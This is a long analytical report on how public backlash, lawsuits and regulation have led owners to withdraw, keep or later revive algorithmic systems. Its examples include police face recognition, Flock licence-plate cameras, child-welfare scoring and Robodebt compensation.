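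Zoom handled the complaint about its backgrounds in private and kept the feature. Repairing it made more sense than removing it because many users wanted to hide their living rooms, whereas Twitter could drop its cropping tool and lose almost nothing. But Twitter published its measurements and reasons, and users could see that the cropping had stopped. Zoom users with darker skin had to find out for themselves whether the backgrounds had improved.

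### Live face recognition in Britain

British police have been openly expanding their use of live face recognition. The Metropolitan Police marks its deployments with signs and says it immediately deletes the data of people who do not match its watchlist. Passers-by may miss the signs, but journalists and campaigners know where the cameras are, and the force publishes its results.

The police defend the technology mainly by pointing to those results. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. The force says nobody was arrested because of a false alert that year. Officers let four of the ten wrongly flagged people walk on and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

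Critics such as the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that, according to the same report, most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist also includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom police may want to check for breaches of court orders. This is a broader purpose than catching fugitives, though supporters of the cameras may regard it as a benefit.

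BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. Chance is not a good explanation, even with so few cases. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been black, eight or more out of ten would be black only about 1% of the time. The software may be worse at telling black faces apart, or black people may be over-represented on the watchlist, which would give black passers-by more faces to resemble. The force says that independent testing by the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds the force uses, which is better evidence against the first explanation than the second.

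Opponents have tried most of the usual forms of pressure. Biometric Update reported that about 53,000 people signed a petition against live face recognition. Campaigners also challenged the Metropolitan Police in court and lost in 2026. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that about 80% of Londoners supported the technology, slightly below the 85% the force reported in 2025. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) describes polling in which most Londoners raised concerns, such as errors, racial bias and privacy. Both findings can be true, since someone can want the police to use face recognition to catch a rapist and still worry about who else is on the watchlist.

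The government has responded with both new rules and more cameras. In November 2026, the Home Office promised a law that would let police use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The same announcement reported an £11 million investment to triple the number of face recognition vans. Backlash seems to have helped fix the rules, while use of the system grew.

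The government also cited a six-month trial of cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Crime also changes for other reasons, so without a similar area for comparison, that fall doesn't show what the cameras achieved.

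Police plan to install permanent live facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Police in Norwich first used the technology in November and scanned more than 7,000 people without a match (Crow's Nest, *Norwich police used live facial recognition*, 2026). Results like that weaken the argument for a deployment without creating a victim who is angry about it.

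### Doorbells and number plates in the United States

The largest American dispute over recognition tools in 2026 has been about cameras that recognise cars. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read their number plates and alert police to plates on a list. Police can also search the records of cameras in other towns. According to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026), volunteers have mapped more than 135,000 number-plate cameras across the country, four in five of them made by Flock.

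Many people heard of Flock because of a Super Bowl commercial that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, ran in February 2026. It showed a network of cameras finding a lost dog, and viewers imagined the same network looking for people. Ring soon ended a planned partnership with Flock, although the dog-finding feature had nothing to do with Flock, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). Ring told Fortune (2026) that the link had never gone live and would have taken more time and resources than expected. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) called the decision an important step and mentioned the public backlash. But the decision only cancelled a plan, and it did not affect the feature that had frightened people.

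Opposition to Flock itself grew as evidence emerged of how police used the cameras. In Pflugerville, Texas, resident Sam Aly learned through a records request that outside agencies had searched the city's data 1.6 million times. The council voted unanimously to end the contract, and the city manager had staff cover the lenses before the vote (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). Drivers could not have noticed the searches, which became known because the system logged them and state law gave residents the right to request the records.

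Misuse by individual officers created identifiable victims. Authorities in Kentucky accused an officer of using the cameras to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The city's police then declined to renew their contract, citing a dispute over who owned the data, but were still negotiating with the company in September.

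The opposition crossed party lines. Two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day in August (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Within a week, the Republican governor of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and Florida banned all number-plate readers from state highways.

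Estimates of how many places have dropped Flock vary. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Secure Justice of 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone. ABC News cited a Politico count of just over 50 for the year. Much of the gap comes from timing, because Politico published on 9 August and Secure Justice's figures imply about 75 for January to July. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions, and it records the date of a vote or announcement, which may come well before anyone turns the cameras off.

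Flock says it has gained about ten new city customers for every one that did not renew in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities use its products. If that ratio covered all 165 cancellations that Secure Justice counted in the first eight months of the year, Flock would have signed up about 1,650 communities in that period, a third of its total, so the company probably counts fewer losses than its critics do. But 214 departures are only about 4% of 5,000, so Flock can grow despite a record number of cancellations.

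Kenneth Gray, who teaches criminal justice at the University of New Haven, defended the cameras, telling ABC News that a Flock camera might have solved some crimes that remain unsolved. Flock has also tried to address the problem by cutting the default time it keeps data from 30 days to seven. That limits how far back an officer can trace someone's movements, but an officer who checks every day can still track an ex-partner.

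Flock was easier to fight than Clearview or Rite Aid's system because its cameras stand on poles where people can photograph and map them, and because many of its contracts come before a local council whose meetings residents can attend. But each council decides only for its own area, so drivers from Pflugerville still pass cameras in other towns. Similarly, some cities dropped the crime-forecasting software PredPol while others kept it.

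Ending a contract does not always end the surveillance in a town. Some cities have switched to rival camera companies, which privacy experts consider no better than Flock (Diaz, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*). In other places, Flock's cameras stayed in service after the contract ended. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, reported that police departments whose requests the company had ignored were unplugging the cameras or taking them down themselves.

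## What makes an owner give in

Google removed its satellite-image button after a day, while the British government is paying for more face recognition vans despite a petition and a lawsuit. Four studies that compared dozens or hundreds of cases help explain why some owners give in and others don't. All four rely mostly on public records, so nearly every system they cover had already attracted attention.

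### How rarely owners withdraw a system

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm*, examined 1,060 entries that the AIAAIC repository had received before December 2024. In 541 (51%), the company or person responsible made a public statement, whether an apology, an excuse or a denial. Regulators, journalists or companies investigated 357 incidents (34%), and 176 (17%) led to legal action. Public outcry, such as protests, petitions or criticism on social media, occurred in 95 (9%). Developers changed a system's design in 112 cases (11%), but owners discontinued a product, feature or dataset in only 47 (4.4%).

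Chappidi and Singh searched the same repository and found a similar share of abandoned systems, 4.3%, but this agreement is little evidence about withdrawals that never made the news. The other 96% of incidents aren't all cases of an owner refusing to stop, because in some the owner had nothing obvious to withdraw. In one, police arrested a Massachusetts man accused of cyberstalking with fake nude images that he had made with AI tools.

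A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did the coding. Xiao and colleagues compared its answers with human judgments on 200 incidents, 20 for each type of action. It was right 87% of the time overall and 85% of the time for discontinuations (17 of 20). An error rate like that matters much more for a category of 47 than for one of 541.

The paper's other scores imply that all three mistakes were false alarms. The paper scored whether the model had correctly named who acted, but only for discontinuations that people had confirmed. That score was 92.86%, or 6.5 out of 7, so people had apparently confirmed seven of the ten discontinuations the model had marked. If three in ten of the 47 were false alarms, about 33 real discontinuations would remain, or 3% of all incidents. But the model may also have missed some. People checked only about ten incidents that it had not marked. If it had overlooked a discontinuation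 in 5% of such incidents, people checking ten would still find none 60% of the time, and the true total would be about 50 higher. The safest estimate is that owners discontinued something after a few per cent of the incidents.

Xiao and colleagues do not report how many incidents involved both outcry and discontinuation. The number could be anywhere from zero to 47, so between none and about half of the outcries could have ended in a discontinuation. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about four incidents to involve both by chance.

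Public criticism led to withdrawal in some individual cases but not others. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, dropped a filter meant to make people look "hot" after users objected that it reflected racist standards of beauty. The consultancy McKinsey had worked on a system for analysing violence at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail. That system stayed in use after the news organisation ProPublica exposed problems with it.

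The figure for outcry also understates total backlash, because the model had instructions to ignore critical news coverage unless the article described a public reaction. An investigation by journalists that forced an owner to act would not have counted if there was no protest or petition.

### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

By September 2020, Redden and colleagues had found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. For each one, they recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to the decision.

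| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
| --- | --- |
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by campaign groups, researchers or other citizens | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
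| Decision by the supplier to stop offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The numbers add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system. Outcry was usually accompanied by other factors, and the most common factor was doubt about whether the system did its job. Officials in Victoria, Australia, for example, gave up an American health-record system because it did not meet local requirements. An owner can notice that kind of failure without critics and loses little by acting on it.

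Officials may also find it easier to say that a tool performed badly than to admit that campaigners forced them to stop using it, so pressure could have mattered more in some of the 31 cases than officials acknowledged. In other cases, pressure led officials to examine a system they might have left alone. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group in Los Angeles, researched two crime-forecasting programmes, LASER and PredPol, and called for the police department's inspector general to review them. The review found a range of problems, and the police suspended LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020. Because the campaign helped to bring about the review, it is hard to say which of the two ended the programmes.

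Protest was more clearly decisive in Boston, where an algorithm had rearranged school bus times to make them fairer between neighbourhoods. The new times surprised parents, many complained about the disruption, and the city stopped the plan. Like the English exam grades, the bus times affected many families at once, and each family could compare the result with the old arrangement.

Only 31 of the 61 systems (not the same 31 that officials thought ineffective) had reached regular use. Critical media coverage contributed to the withdrawal of 17 of these, and a government review or legal challenge led to the withdrawal of 18. Another 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoria, mostly on face recognition, that came before any known use. The remaining 12 systems ended during development or after a pilot.

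Of the 19 cases of legal action, nine were city council votes to ban a technology and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still undecided, and one prompted the owner to stop before a judge reviewed the system. The 80% success rate probably overstates how often such challenges work, because Redden and colleagues searched for cancelled systems and would rarely have found a lawsuit that failed to stop one.

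Every system in the table ended, so the table can't show whether media criticism made that more likely. Systems that governments kept may have attracted just as much criticism. France's benefits fund, for instance, kept scoring households after campaigners published the source code it used.

### Seven factors in 40 campaigns

Johnson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including 16 campaigns that had not removed a system. They compared owners who gave in within days with owners who took years or never gave in, and identified seven factors that seemed to make a difference.

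Three of these concern the system and its purpose. Owners gave in sooner if a system had direct users and no other work depended on it. Their reason for adopting it, which Johnson and colleagues call its value proposition, also mattered. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software called YieldStar that recommends daily rents. Part of the appeal of such software was that it would raise rents when human letting agents had "too much empathy" to do so. Critics can attack that aim in public, but exposing it is unlikely to shock landlords who adopted the software partly to raise rents. RealPage was still offering YieldStar at the end of 2023.

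Owners are more likely to give in if they announce a system early, because critics can object before anybody depends on it. With help from a legal group, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex, fought their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance, and the landlord dropped the plan within a year. Critics also do better if they can test the system, which they couldn't do in Jordan. The government there uses an algorithm to rank families for cash assistance and won't publish the 57 indicators it considers. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, could interview applicants but could not run the algorithm. After complaints, the government stopped using it to set the amount each family received, but still used it to decide which families received anything.

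The remaining two factors are the visibility of the criticism and the legal environment. Owners were more likely to respond promptly when posts spread widely or the press covered the story. New laws that banned a specific kind of tool took much less time and money than lawsuits based on older laws. Courts also tended to hold the organisation using a system responsible, so a vendor lost little when one customer had to stop using it.

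The seven features tend to occur together, so it is difficult to tell which matters most. A chatbot, for example, has direct users, works on its own, lets anybody test it and produces failures that people can share, while a formula for home care has none of these features. Reading the histories of forty cases isn't enough to separate the effects.

The withdrawal of England's exam formula is slightly useful as evidence because it shows that an owner can act quickly without pressure from direct users if the harm is obvious and a substitute is ready.

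### How long owners held out

Johnson and colleagues' *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* records how long a system lasted after it was first criticized. The table below shows the number of entries in each field.

| Field | Cases | Ended within a month | Ended in a month to a year | Took over a year | Ended, delay not given | Not ended, or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
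| Online platforms | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Employment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Education | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Child welfare | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Family and social services | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefits | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Housing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Face recognition | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Predictive policing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
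| All | 40 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 16 |

All four chatbots ended within a month of the first public criticism, which is when the database starts counting. Tessa's owner, however, had received a private complaint seven months before the viral post. The database also classes Galactica as repaired, because Meta closed only the public demo.

Courts helped end six of the systems. Five of these, in Arkansas, Idaho, Houston, the Netherlands and the German state of Hesse, took more than a year to end. The database lists the sixth, the face recognition system in São Paulo's metro, as ending less than a month after criticism began. That seems to conflict with the paper by Johnson and colleagues, which reports that every ending forced by a court or regulator took significantly longer than the others.

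The database entry is almost certainly wrong to put the delay between the first criticism and the court's order at less than a month. It dates the system to 2020, the first criticism to less than a year later, and the order to 2022. The mistake probably comes from counting from the lawsuit. *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (Global Voices, 2022) reports that public defenders and civil-society groups sued at the beginning of March 2022 and won an order on 23 March. But they had first gone to court in February 2020, to find out how the metro would protect passengers' data. Court records list the same five organisations in both cases (São Paulo Court of Justice, 2020, 2022). The delay was just over two years counted from that first court action.

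The order also stopped only part of the project. According to a document from the metro's appeal at the São Paulo Court of Justice, the judge barred the metro from capturing and processing passengers' biometric data for face recognition but allowed it to install the system. The metro therefore did not have to start from nothing when it deployed a replacement later that year.

Rite Aid's entry has the opposite problem. The database dates the end of the pharmacy chain's face recognition to the regulator's ban in 2023, more than a year after the first criticism, although the chain had stopped using it by 2020. Correcting both entries leaves the table's totals unchanged but changes its result for courts, because all six court cases took over a year.

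Two other entries show government bodies acting within a month. In 2023, journalists reported that a new policy for allocating donated livers had hurt patients in poorer states. The US health department said the next day that it would change the process. In 2015, New Zealand's social development minister stopped a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. The system had not yet gone into use. Each government controlled the programme in question. Johnson and colleagues' claim about delay applies better to courts and regulators that have to overrule a reluctant owner.

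The table probably makes campaigns look shorter than they are. It can give a delay only for systems that ended, so it leaves out years of criticism that have not yet removed a system. For example, Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk of further domestic violence, and the system was still running when the researchers finished.

### Oregon and Allegheny County

Most comparisons between owners involve very different systems, but those in Oregon and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more alike. Since 2016, Allegheny has used a tool that scores families reported to its child-welfare hotline and helps staff decide which ones to investigate. In 2018, Oregon introduced a tool modelled on Allegheny's.

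In April 2022, an Associated Press investigation of the Allegheny tool raised concerns that such software could worsen racial disparities. Within weeks, Oregon decided to drop its version (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). A 19 May email told staff that hotline workers would stop using it at the end of June, according to Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations*. Johnson and colleagues put the gap between the story and the decision at two weeks, but the email came at least 19 days after the story. Allegheny, the main subject of the story, kept its tool. Fortune (2023) reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, and the county was still using it at the end of that year.

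Publicity can't explain the difference, since the same investigation prompted both disputes and focused on the owner that held out. Oregon's families also had no better access to the evidence, because neither place told families their scores, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Oregon's tool was arguably the milder of the two, as it used only the state's own child-welfare records and included a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias.

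Political pressure may explain part of it. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, contacted the state's human services department immediately after the story and asked about racial bias. Oregon also had a substitute, the Structured Decision Making method, which many other child-welfare agencies already used. According to an Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center, a state spokesman said that officials had long been considering a change. If so, the story may have hastened a decision Oregon was already close to making. Officials have an obvious reason to deny reacting to the press, but the available substitute makes the account plausible.

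Allegheny probably had more to lose than Oregon. Its tool carried the county's name and had become a model for others, including Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing one like it. Oregon could drop a copy and adopt what its neighbours used, whereas Allegheny would have had to abandon a programme it was known for. This is a guess about motives, and one comparison can't confirm it, but it fits the quick withdrawals of chatbots and image features, most of which did their owners little harm.

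### The price of a lawsuit in Houston

When an owner has more to lose, its critics may have to go to court, which is expensive even with a union's support. In 2011, Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS. It predicted pupils' test scores from their earlier results and attributed the difference between predicted and actual scores to their teachers. People began criticizing the system within a year.

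The local teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. They could not check their ratings because SAS treated its calculations as a trade secret. The district acknowledged that correcting a mistake would be costly, because it would have to pay for a new analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. The district stopped using the ratings in 2016. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers' claim could go to trial, and the district then settled.

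According to Redden and colleagues, the teachers challenged the ratings for lack of due process. They could argue that it was unfair to put their jobs at risk over a number they had no way to check, without having to prove that any particular rating was wrong. Proving that would have been nearly impossible without the calculations. Even so, the ratings lasted about five years, and the settlement came after they ended.

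Most people subject to an algorithm are in a weaker position than Houston's teachers, who knew that the district was rating them, worked alongside others with the same complaint and paid dues to an organisation that could hire lawyers. The disabled people in Idaho were not organised in this way when the state cut their budgets. Owners also have a reason to wait, because lawsuits are expensive and many critics will run out of money or patience before a judge hears their case.

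### Who gets a response

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database to see which drew a reply. The database's editors have been marking official responses since 2023, and had marked them in 48 of the incidents, or 5%. Only five of the 163 marked reports contained what the editors wanted, a direct, official statement from the developer or the organisation using the system. The rest quoted a spokesperson or described what victims, schools or politicians had done.

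Xiao and colleagues' figure of 51% differs mostly because they counted any public statement from those responsible, including a denial quoted in a news article. Owners often respond to reporters but rarely volunteer an account of what went wrong.

Responsibility is clearest when one organisation both built and deployed the system. Such incidents made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with a response, though with so few incidents that gap could be chance. Incidents in which nobody could identify either the developer or the deployer showed a much larger gap in the opposite direction, at 9% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Most involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people. After fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, one victim and her mother lobbied in Washington,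 and politicians promised new laws. The families turned to lawmakers partly because they had no identifiable owner to put pressure on.

Richards, Benn and Zilka also suggest that large technology companies respond more seriously to harmed organisations than to harmed users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay's racist tweets, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. This evidence is thin because it rests on two incidents. Counting official responses can also leave out the most important thing an owner did, which in Tay's case was taking it offline within a day.

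Government systems drew few responses even when the harm was severe. In the cases where a public body used a known developer's product, the only official response found covered two incidents involving face recognition in Detroit. That response, which followed three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, defended the technology and promised more safeguards.

### The missing denominator

None of these studies can be used to estimate how likely an owner is to give in. Researchers can't calculate how often an outcry ends in a withdrawal, because there is no list of all outcries, including those that died down without result. They also can't calculate how often a harmful system is withdrawn, because no list includes the systems whose harm nobody has noticed. The AIAAIC repository most closely resembles a list of harmful systems that made the news.

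The withdrawal rate among systems that make the news can be higher or lower than the rate among all harmful systems, depending on how many owners withdraw quietly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 harmful systems make the news and owners withdraw 44 of them, or 4.4%, while another 9,000 do harm that never becomes public. If owners quietly withdraw 10 of the 9,000, the overall rate is 0.5%. If they quietly withdraw 900, it is 9.4%. Amazon's withdrawal of an experimental tool for screening job applicants was a quiet one. The company gave up the tool in 2017, and outsiders learned of its bias against women only afterwards.

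Backlash can't cause a withdrawal if nobody outside knows about the system or its harm. Counting all 9,000 hidden cases would therefore lower the share of harmful systems that backlash removes, no matter how many of them the owners dropped for their own reasons. The published rates almost certainly overstate that share.

The selection effect also distorts the findings on the seven factors. All 40 campaigns involved some visible criticism, so Johnson and colleagues could only compare low visibility with high visibility. Visibility probably matters more than their comparison suggests, because it leaves out systems that drew no visible criticism. The delay table leaves them out too, since it includes a system only after criticism has begun.

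According to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited by WHYY, child welfare agencies in at least 26 states had considered using algorithmic tools, and agencies in at least 11 had deployed them. Oregon stopped using its tool, and Redden and colleagues report that Illinois stopped using one in 2017 after two years. If the count includes both states, at most 18% of the states that deployed a tool are known to have given one up entirely. That is much higher than 4.4%, but it covers every state that deployed a tool, whether or not the tool did harm. Nobody has a list of the tools that harmed families, and families who aren't allowed to see their scores can't easily help compile one.

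## After the withdrawal: redress, lasting effects and return

Withdrawing a system stops it from affecting new people, but its past decisions usually stand. Johnson and colleagues found this in most cases where an owner abandoned a system already in use. For example, job applicants whom software had rejected were not reconsidered. When Oregon stopped scoring families in 2022, it did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations, as far as the researchers could tell.

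### When owners redo past decisions

England's exam grades and Idaho's care budgets are exceptions. The exam boards reissued the grades, and Idaho agreed in a settlement to keep providing the original amounts to people whose budgets the formula had cut.

In both places, the formula's owner knew whom it had affected and had an alternative on file, either the teacher's grade or the earlier budget, so nobody had to reassess each case. By contrast, an employer undoing an automated rejection would have to assess the application again, and the job would probably be gone. Oregon would have had to work out what its staff would have decided about each family without a score.

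### What four governments paid

If an owner can't redo a decision, it can still compensate people for the consequences. The table excludes refunds of money that governments wrongly took.

| Case | Compensation | Recipients | Latest state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt, Australia | A$112 million, then A$475 million | People who had repaid false debts; then about 125,000 registered claimants | First sum paid in 2022; payments from the second due from late 2026 |
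| MiDAS, Michigan | US$20 million | About 3,000 of some 40,000 people falsely accused | Approved in January 2024, with payments due by that March |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | €30,000 per family, more for larger losses | Well over 30,000 recognised victims | Began in December 2020; many larger claims still open in 2025 |
| Home care, Arkansas | US$460,000 | Three plaintiffs | Hundreds of others unpaid when Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024 |

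Australia's government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts and settled the class action for A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then published documents about what officials had known. Two members of the class used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million before the appeal hearing. Beach approved the new deal on 23 June 2026. The two settlements totalled about five times the original sum, so the secrecy that had kept the scheme running probably also made the first settlement much smaller.

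People who repaid more than they owed can claim a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. People who repaid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. Paying for psychological harm is unusual. None of the owners that Johnson and colleagues studied had done so.

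SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, fewer than a third of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. The government sent notices to eligible people and extended the deadline, but those who did not register will get nothing from the new fund. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Payment of individual claims would then start more than eight years after the withdrawal, about twice as long as Robodebt lasted.

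The company that helped fund the appeal was awarded A$35 million from the compensation fund and has gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Any increase could come out of the money for claimants. The government also had to promise new rules so that compensation would not count as income and reduce recipients' benefits (Australian Government, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*).

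Michigan first reimbursed people for money it had wrongly taken, and many spent it on the legal fees from fighting the accusation, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some had lost homes or gone bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years later. The state agreed to the US$20 million settlement in October 2022, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Divided equally among 3,000 people, it would come to about US$6,700 each before any legal fees.

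One reason so few people shared the money is a 2019 ruling by Michigan's Supreme Court. Legal News reported that the court allowed claims only from people whose money the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015. The State of Michigan (2022) confirmed that the decision reduced the number of eligible claimants. MiDAS had started in October 2013, so the ruling excluded people who lost money in its first 17 months, who also had the least chance of knowing that others faced the same false accusation.

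Vendors seldom pay compensation. In Arkansas the state paid the whole settlement, and interRAI, which had developed the formula, paid nothing. Michigan is a partial exception, as four people who sued the contractors behind MiDAS settled for a total of US$180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

Michigan also took a long time to replace the software. It was still using MiDAS when it chose the consultancy Deloitte to build a successor (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022)). The new system, MiUI, started on 9 November 2026, 11 years after the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings. According to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026), MiUI automates routine tasks so that staff can spend more time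 on unusual claims.

### How rare compensation is

Xiao and colleagues found compensation in only 65 of their 1,060 incidents (6%). More incidents, 114, led to penalties such as fines, criminal charges or dismissals, but fines generally go to the government instead of the people harmed. Compensation amounts varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over damaging autocomplete suggestions, while a background-check company and its subsidiary paid US$10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports.

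The 6% figure may rise as slow cases finish. The incidents had all entered the repository before December 2024, and Michigan's victims waited almost nine years for their settlement. The figure also excludes private payments that never reached the news. But people can't claim compensation for harm they haven't noticed, so the share of all harmful systems that lead to compensation is probably below 6%.

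Harm from benefit systems is also easier to compensate than harm from most other systems, because the government has a record of each person it billed and the amount it took. NEDA would have found it much harder to work out which of Tessa's 2,500 users had become ill from following the chatbot's diet advice.

### The algorithmic imprint

A decision can carry traces of the old system even after the system's owner has redone it. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) calls these lasting effects an "imprint". They include data collected for the algorithm, working habits it required, and damage to relationships or mental health.

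Their example is the 2020 A levels in Bangladesh, where many pupils take exams set by British boards. The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them twice. As in England, the boards used a formula to adjust teachers' grades. The boards published the results on 11 August, and pupils in Bangladesh protested too. On 17 August, the international board whose timeline the study follows announced that no student would get a lower grade than their teacher had given. All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same.

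The algorithm had already influenced the teachers' grades, however. It needed a ranking without ties, so a teacher with two equally good pupils had to put one above the other. Every teacher in the study said this requirement had affected the grades they gave. A teacher might, for example, have given the lower-ranked pupil a lower grade to make the ranking look consistent. When the boards went back to the teachers' grades, they did not ask for new ones.

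The boards' request for evidence of past performance also suited British schools better than Bangladeshi ones. Pupils in Bangladesh often do most of their studying in the last 30 to 60 days before an exam, and few of the schools in the study had kept careful records of earlier work. Teachers quickly set mock exams from old papers to fill the gap, and many pupils completed them using the published answers. The restored grades were based partly on these mock exams.

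Teachers received no extra pay for this work and took much of the blame. One had 83 missed calls within two hours on results day. Some pupils later apologised, but the experience stayed with both teachers and pupils despite the higher grades.

The study is better evidence that an imprint existed than of how large it was. The researchers did not compare the grades with ones that teachers had given without a ranking. In the second round of interviews, they introduced the idea of an imprint and asked directly whether the ranking had changed how teachers graded, which may have encouraged teachers to say yes. Some of the problems also came from cancelling the exams, because teachers would have needed to improvise grades even if no algorithm had been planned.

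### Which systems came back

A withdrawal often leaves the software, equipment or data in place, which makes it cheaper to bring the system back. Xiao and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a discontinued feature has been removed permanently, and that similar functions may reappear in another form.

| System | Withdrawal | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | 2020 | The company changed its name and later sold its technology |
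| Lee Luda | January 2021 | A retrained version launched in October 2022 |
| Facebook's face recognition | November 2021 | Meta began testing face matching for other purposes in October 2024 |
| São Paulo metro's face recognition | March 2022 | The operator deployed a new system within the year |
| Gemini's pictures of people | February 2024 | Google began restoring them in August 2024 |
| Muse Image's use of public Instagram accounts | July 2026 | No known return by early December 2026 |
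| Google Earth's "Create image" button | July 2026 | No known return by early December 2026 |

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and dropped the word "predictive" from its slogan, in which it now promised community policing based on data. The company announced the name in March 2021, probably almost a year after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software in April 2020, though Johnson and colleagues put the gap at one month. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology. SoundThinking was still maintaining versions of the crime-forecasting software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

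Facebook had used face recognition to suggest the names of people in photos. In 2021 it announced that it would close the system and delete more than a billion people's face data, but it kept the underlying technology. Ehsan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the company's other platforms were still using the algorithm. In 2024 the company tested face recognition for narrower purposes, catching scam adverts that used celebrities' faces and helping people recover locked accounts. Users who had objected only to automatic name suggestions might accept these uses, but those who objected to the company analysing faces at all would not.

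None of the companies that limited police use of face recognition in 2020 is known to have formally reversed its decision. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM had promised only to stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and in 2023 it won a contract to work on a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. The company said the contract was consistent with its promise.

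Virginia and New Orleans both loosened their bans on police face recognition in 2022, as concern about crime grew. Laws can therefore be less permanent than they look, although changing one at least requires a public vote.

### Failure or correction?

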